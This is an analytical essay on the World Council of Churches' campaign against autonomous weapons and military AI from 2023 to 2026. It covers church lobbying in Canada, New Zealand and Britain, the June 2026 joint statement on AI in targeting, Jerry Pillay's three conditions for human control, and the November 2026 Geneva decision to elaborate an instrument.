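The 2023 demand no longer includes the word "pre-emptive", and the signatories say that increasingly autonomous weapons are already in use. Like the ICRC's two-tier proposal, the 2023 wording would let a navy keep a gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, provided the crew had meaningful control over when and where it operated. This answers one of the easier objections, that a ban would strip ships of their defences.

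The new demand also fits the campaigners' idea of "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data on which machines then act. The clearest example is a weapon that targets people by heat, shape or face. A weapon that targets armoured vehicles is a less clear case, because its target profile describes a vehicle. But there are people inside, and nobody has considered whether this crew should die at this moment, so Cocksworth's objection applies to their deaths too. The 2023 text could allow such a weapon, depending on how much control counts as meaningful, so the demand is now narrower than the theology behind it. That may well be a sensible concession to get a treaty, but the signatories do not discuss it.

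It is unclear how firmly the WCC has adopted the change. The text was joint, and Prove and Philpot-Nissen continued to speak in simpler terms. In the World Council of Churches' *Stop Killer Robots Campaign receives Golden Dove International Peace Prize* (2024), Prove called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, and Philpot-Nissen called for "a global ban on the development and use of killer robots". This may only be shorthand, but a member church that read both texts could reasonably wonder which one to take to its government.

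The more moderate demand also failed to win over the governments that mattered most. The CCW's expert group met in Geneva that month, and Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) reported that the meeting ended without agreement on any legally binding controls. By then, about 90 states wanted binding rules. Russia led the opposition, and a few other large military powers also opposed a ban.

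### Lobbying in Canada and New Zealand

In May 2022 a commission of the Canadian Council of Churches, which has 26 member churches, wrote to Canada's foreign minister, Mélanie Joly. The letter, *Statement on Autonomous Weapons* (2022), quotes and endorses the WCC's 2021 plea and asks Canada to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It goes further than the plea by calling the delegation of such decisions to machines a *malum in se*, something wrong in itself. The commission sent copies to politicians from several parties and to Prove at the WCC.

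Canadian churches already had expertise on autonomous weapons, independently of the WCC, through Project Ploughshares, a church-backed Canadian peace research organisation that had worked on the subject since about 2015. One of its researchers, Marijan, says in Anglican Journal's *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare* that the organisation learned of the issue through colleagues at Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The WCC's plea gave the churches a common text to sign.

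New Zealand's churches and peace groups were unusually active, and supplied six of the fifteen endorsers of the 2023 statement. One of them, the aid agency Christian World Service (CWS), recommends the WCC's guide to congregations and has backed a petition to the government. CWS's *Stop Killer Robots* acknowledges that the government has already committed to international efforts to ban and regulate the weapons. CWS therefore also asks for a law against developing, producing or using them in New Zealand. Such a law would make the country's diplomatic position binding at home, though it would not restrain any of the large military powers.

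### Britain

Britain was a more important target because it had opposed new law from the start. Its churches also had a direct route to lawmakers that most others lack, since 26 Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords. Cocksworth was one of them, and served on the 14-member committee that studied AI in weapon systems. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. According to Church Times, it recommended a complete ban only on AI in nuclear command and control. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the Bishop of Newcastle, Helen-Ann Hartley, assumed that such weapons would be made and argued that designers should build human values into them during development.

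The Catholic bishops of England and Wales, whose church is outside the WCC, also set conditions in *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*. They ask for a human operator, human input from research through to use, and systems that can never go against the operator's instructions.

Outside Parliament, the Joint Public Issues Team lobbies on behalf of the Baptists, the Methodists and the United Reformed Church. Its *Banning killer robots?* (2025) invited people to ask their MPs to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target humans. This matches the WCC's 2023 demand rather than its older one, though the team credits the argument to Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British advocacy group. Minor argued that machines that target people will inevitably reproduce prejudices such as racism and sexism.

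The British government had given several reasons for its reluctance. When campaigners wrote to Philip Hammond, foreign secretary in the mid-2010s, he agreed that British policy needed developing but was not persuaded by the principle of meaningful human control, according to UNA-UK, an association that supports the United Nations. By 2021 Britain's stated position was that people would always control its weapons and that none would be able to attack without that control. The Joint Public Issues Team wrote in 2025 that Britain also preferred technical discussions in the CCW to a new treaty. Both groups wanted Britain to do more, so a minister might describe the government's position more favourably.

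Britain promises human control but resists a rule requiring it, probably because a promise lets it decide for itself what counts as control, while a treaty would give other states a say. Britain can also make the usual case for the CCW, that the major military powers belong to it. The churches' team replied that the CCW was deadlocked, and that arms developers would take more notice of a treaty than of guidelines from an expert group.

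The team thought British support for a UN consultation in New York in May 2025 might be a sign of greater openness. Eighteen months later it was still asking Britain to act. In an open letter to the new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, 33 Christian leaders urged Britain to support the opening of negotiations and to back legally binding controls. The signatories included senior figures from the Church of England and the Church of Scotland, and Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, according to the Baptist Union of Great Britain's *Show moral leadership on AI weapons control*. They wrote of the "inalienable dignity of the human person", as the WCC had in its 2021 plea. The Joint Public Issues Team's *Future of Arms* (2026) dates the letter to 10 November 2026, six days before the Review Conference opened in Geneva.

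## 2025 and 2026: human control, military AI and the decision in Geneva

In 2026 the WCC's work on autonomous weapons became part of a wider concern with AI. Its leaders began to criticise technology companies as well as governments, and in June the WCC signed an appeal against software that helps officers choose targets. Diplomats in Geneva were still working on the narrower question of weapons that choose targets by themselves.

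### From weapons to AI in general

On 25 February 2026 the WCC hosted an online panel on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. More than 200 people attended. According to the World Council of Churches' *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026), the speakers discussed the AI arms race between the United States and China and whether international rules could limit it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared technology to fire, which people want for cooking but not for burning down a neighbour's house. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, asked who benefits from a technical advance in the short run and in the long run.

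The panel's moderator came from the WCC's commission on health, not from the CCIA, and the WCC's account of the discussion does not mention autonomous weapons. The arms race is still relevant to these weapons, because a government that expects its rival to build them has a reason not to give them up.

In June, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, moderator of the WCC's central committee and a former Lutheran bishop of Bavaria, gave the executive committee ten theses on AI. He said churches should neither simply condemn AI nor enthusiastically embrace it (World Council of Churches, 2026). He called responsibility "an indispensable dimension of our relationship to God" and said the rules had not kept pace with the new technology. He was most critical of data corporations, which in his view had become monopolies with power over what people know and how they communicate. The WCC's report of the address does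 not mention weapons either.

The same meeting did produce a text on war, which renewed the appeal for just peace. The World Council of Churches (WCC) summarised it as a call to work for peace by every available means and to reject theologies that justify war, but the summary does not mention AI. The WCC took its new position on military AI three days after the meeting ended, by signing a text that others had written.

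### The joint statement of June 2026

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and Amnesty International wrote the statement and published it on 15 June, when governments opened three days of informal UN exchanges in Geneva on military AI. Its subject is the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, the signatories ask companies to do three things:

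- refuse contracts with armed forces or armed groups that commit possible violations of international law;
- stop selling, exporting or servicing decision-support systems for kill chains and for targeting people;
- keep other decision-support software, including the large language models behind chatbots, out of military decision-making until real accountability and meaningful human control are possible.

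They ask states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting and to disclose how they already use AI in hostilities.

News reports give different numbers of signatories. Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* gave "over 100 organisations", while Palombaro (2026), in *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*, counted 226 signatories. Palombaro's figure combines organisations and individuals and dates from 17 June, five days before Access Now closed the form. The final list has 302 signatories, made up of 137 organisations and 165 individuals. The WCC is number 136 and one of very few religious bodies on the list, along with Pax Christi Ireland and Soka Gakkai International. Dozens of the individuals work for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, though they signed in their own names.

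The signatories' main evidence comes from the war in Iran. They cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets there in the first 48 hours, and an NBC investigation that reported that the American Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude helped support the attacks. They concede that much about the exact role of AI remains unclear. The number of strikes shows that the campaign was fast, but not how many of the targets came from software or how many were unlawful.

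Their demand is also open to an objection Arkin might have made. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says that armed forces use AI to weigh the expected harm to civilians as well as to decide whom to target. A halt to all AI in targeting would therefore also remove a program that warned of a school next to the target. The signatories reply that in practice AI has made war more violent, and that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent this. That may be right about the systems armies now use, but the signatories do not consider whether a program that only warned of civilians would do the same harm.

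This was a much bigger demand than any the WCC had made before. It had asked governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and it was now asking them to stop using software even where a person chooses the target. Prove did not mention this difference. He said the WCC was joining the appeal because it had long advocated "a pre-emptive ban on so-called 'killer robots'".

### Pillay's three conditions

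Jerry Pillay, a South African pastor and the WCC's general secretary, gave a fuller account of human control in his 2026 address to Religions for Peace, an international multi-faith organisation. In the text published by the World Council of Churches, he explains that campaigners coined "meaningful human control" and some governments later adopted it. He takes it to mean that an autonomous system must never have final authority over life and death, and he names three things that people must keep:

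- **Oversight.** People must be able to step in and interrupt the system at any stage.
- **Understanding.** Soldiers and other operators must "fully comprehend" what the system can do, where it fails and what its use may lead to.
- **Accountability.** Human beings must answer for any harm, because a machine cannot suffer punishment or reflect on what it has done.

The second condition is the most demanding. Few soldiers fully understand a guided missile, and even the engineers who build large AI models cannot explain everything the models do. A strict reading of Pillay's condition would rule out most AI in weapons. That would bring him close to the signatories of the joint statement, who hold that meaningful human control of these systems is not currently possible. If the condition requires only good training, most armies would say they already meet it.

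Pillay had also been asked whether the programmer, the commander, the government or the machine itself should answer for harm. He ruled out the machine and named all the others, adding manufacturers and operators. He asked for laws to divide the blame among them, but did not say how they should divide it. His position is more careful than that of the 2014 interfaith declaration, whose signatories thought that nobody would be answerable. Pillay warned that this could happen if the lines of responsibility were unclear, so legislators could close the accountability gap by making them clear.

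### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose software gives an officer a list of 90 people it has identified as enemy fighters, with a name, a location and a score for each. The officer spends twenty seconds on each person and approves strikes on all of them in half an hour. If the software is wrong about one person in ten, the officer has approved strikes on nine people who are not fighters.

The process formally includes oversight, since the officer could have rejected any name and a commander could still call off the strikes. But the nine mistakes look just like the 81 correct entries, so the officer has no reason to question any of those nine.

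The officer completely lacks the necessary understanding, not knowing which data produced the score, how often it is wrong or what kind of person it tends to be wrong about. Twenty seconds is also too short to find out who else is in the house.

Accountability is less clear. Every approval has an officer's name on it, so a person is formally responsible. But the officer can reply that the procedure allowed only twenty seconds, the manufacturer can reply that a person approved each strike, and the commander who set the pace never saw the names. The same list would take fifteen hours at ten minutes per person, so the pace was a choice. The commander who made it seems most to blame, but a court would need a rule that makes the commander responsible.

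The example is invented, and the figures from Iran cannot confirm it. Two thousand targets in 48 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but if many officers worked in parallel, each might have had an hour per target. The signatories want governments to disclose how they use AI in war. Without such information, outsiders cannot tell careful review from the "rubber stamp" described in the statement.

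Long before AI existed, officers approved lists of names without checking them. Software can make this problem much worse. An officer can ask an analyst why a name is on the list, and a team of analysts produces far fewer names in a day than a program does.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not help the nine people, because a person selected each target and the weapon may have been an ordinary bomb dropped by a crewed aircraft. The WCC's 2023 demand would not help them either, because both its ban and its proposed regulation apply to weapons, not to the software that draws up the target list. Covering this case would require rules on how long a review must last, what the officer must be shown and how many targets one person may handle, or else the halt that the joint statement calls for. At an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Spain in February, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also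 asked for laws on military AI in general and dismissed the expected guidelines as unenforceable.

### The Vatican, the United Nations and the Red Cross

Pope Leo XIV dealt with the same problem in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his statement that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force "to opaque or automated processes". The officer's list is opaque, though not fully automated, so the Pope's principle covers a case that a weapons ban would miss. WCC leaders welcomed the encyclical, and Pillay called the campaign for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons the most concrete expression of the Pope's call to "disarm" AI.

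The Vatican's request to governments is narrower than the encyclical. In February its representative repeated a long-standing call for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). In a position paper for the Review Conference, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See asked for the moratorium again. It also asked for a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people and on any others that their users should expect to cause "accidental human casualties". It warned that opposing armies' algorithms might react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

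A moratorium is weaker than the ban Pillay wants, but the Holy See's wording of the prohibition is in one respect stricter than the WCC's 2023 demand. The laws of war accept some unintended deaths if they are proportionate to the military gain. Under the Holy See's wording, an autonomous weapon aimed at a tank would be illegal if its users could expect it to kill a passer-by. The 2023 text might allow the weapon if people had enough control over it.

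António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took two different positions on autonomous weapons within six weeks. Hale (2026), in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, reported that in July he called them "morally repugnant" and wanted a global ban. On 25 August he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly called for bans on some of the weapons and restrictions on others. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, noted that they did not call for a blanket ban. The joint text probably had to fit the ICRC's two-tier proposal. Both leaders still described machines targeting humans as "a moral red line".

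The WCC, the Holy See, the UN and the ICRC all want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. They differ over other autonomous weapons, such as those that attack radar stations. The ICRC would regulate these, the Holy See would suspend their development, and the WCC's position varies between its texts. Pillay's address calls for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, including these, but the 2023 statement would allow them under meaningful human control. Pillay also attributes the call for a pre-emptive ban to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, but Human Rights Watch, a co-founder, describes the coalition's aim as a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

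*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog, argues that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it. The WCC, with most of its members in the global South, might have been expected to emphasize this argument more. The prediction is about who will own the weapons, and it would remain a worry even if the weapons made few mistakes.

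### The last year of expert talks

Under its mandate, the CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument". It met for a week in March 2025 and another in September. The treaty's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

Delegations commented on the draft text before the group's first formal session of 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair asked them not to bring new ideas and hoped to send a finished text to the Review Conference. The group worked through the draft in March and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but reported that a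 record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

Such counts depend on what is being measured. In May, Human Rights Watch put the number of states that supported some legally binding instrument at 130. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. Many governments evidently supported a treaty but had not committed to negotiating one in Geneva. Because the CCW decides by consensus, even the broader support was not enough to start negotiations there.

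### The decision of 21 November

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran past its planned end, finishing after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, as it had in 2024, and forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

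The member states agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, in the words of Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He explained that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". He expected the work to determine which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states may keep under regulation. This is the two-tier approach, so a total ban like the one the WCC asked for in Busan does not seem to be under consideration.

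The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than the noun "instrument". States can elaborate a treaty, but an "international instrument" may also be a political declaration, and the conference did not decide between them. Supporters of a treaty can therefore spend the two years drafting a protocol while the United States and Russia treat the same text as a set of guidelines. Governments, each of which will still have a veto, will have to settle the matter by 2028 if they keep to the timetable.

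Thöni said the result proved that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". This has some merit, because the expert group was previously asked only to list elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, was harsher, saying that delay puts civilians at risk. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider talks outside the CCW.

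Neither news agency's report mentions the WCC. Both quote van Rooijen, whose coalition includes the WCC, and she raised the use of AI "in the targeting cycle" as well as autonomous weapons. The new mandate covers only the weapons, so it would not apply to an officer who spends twenty seconds approving each name on a machine-generated list of targets, whether or not the resulting instrument is binding.
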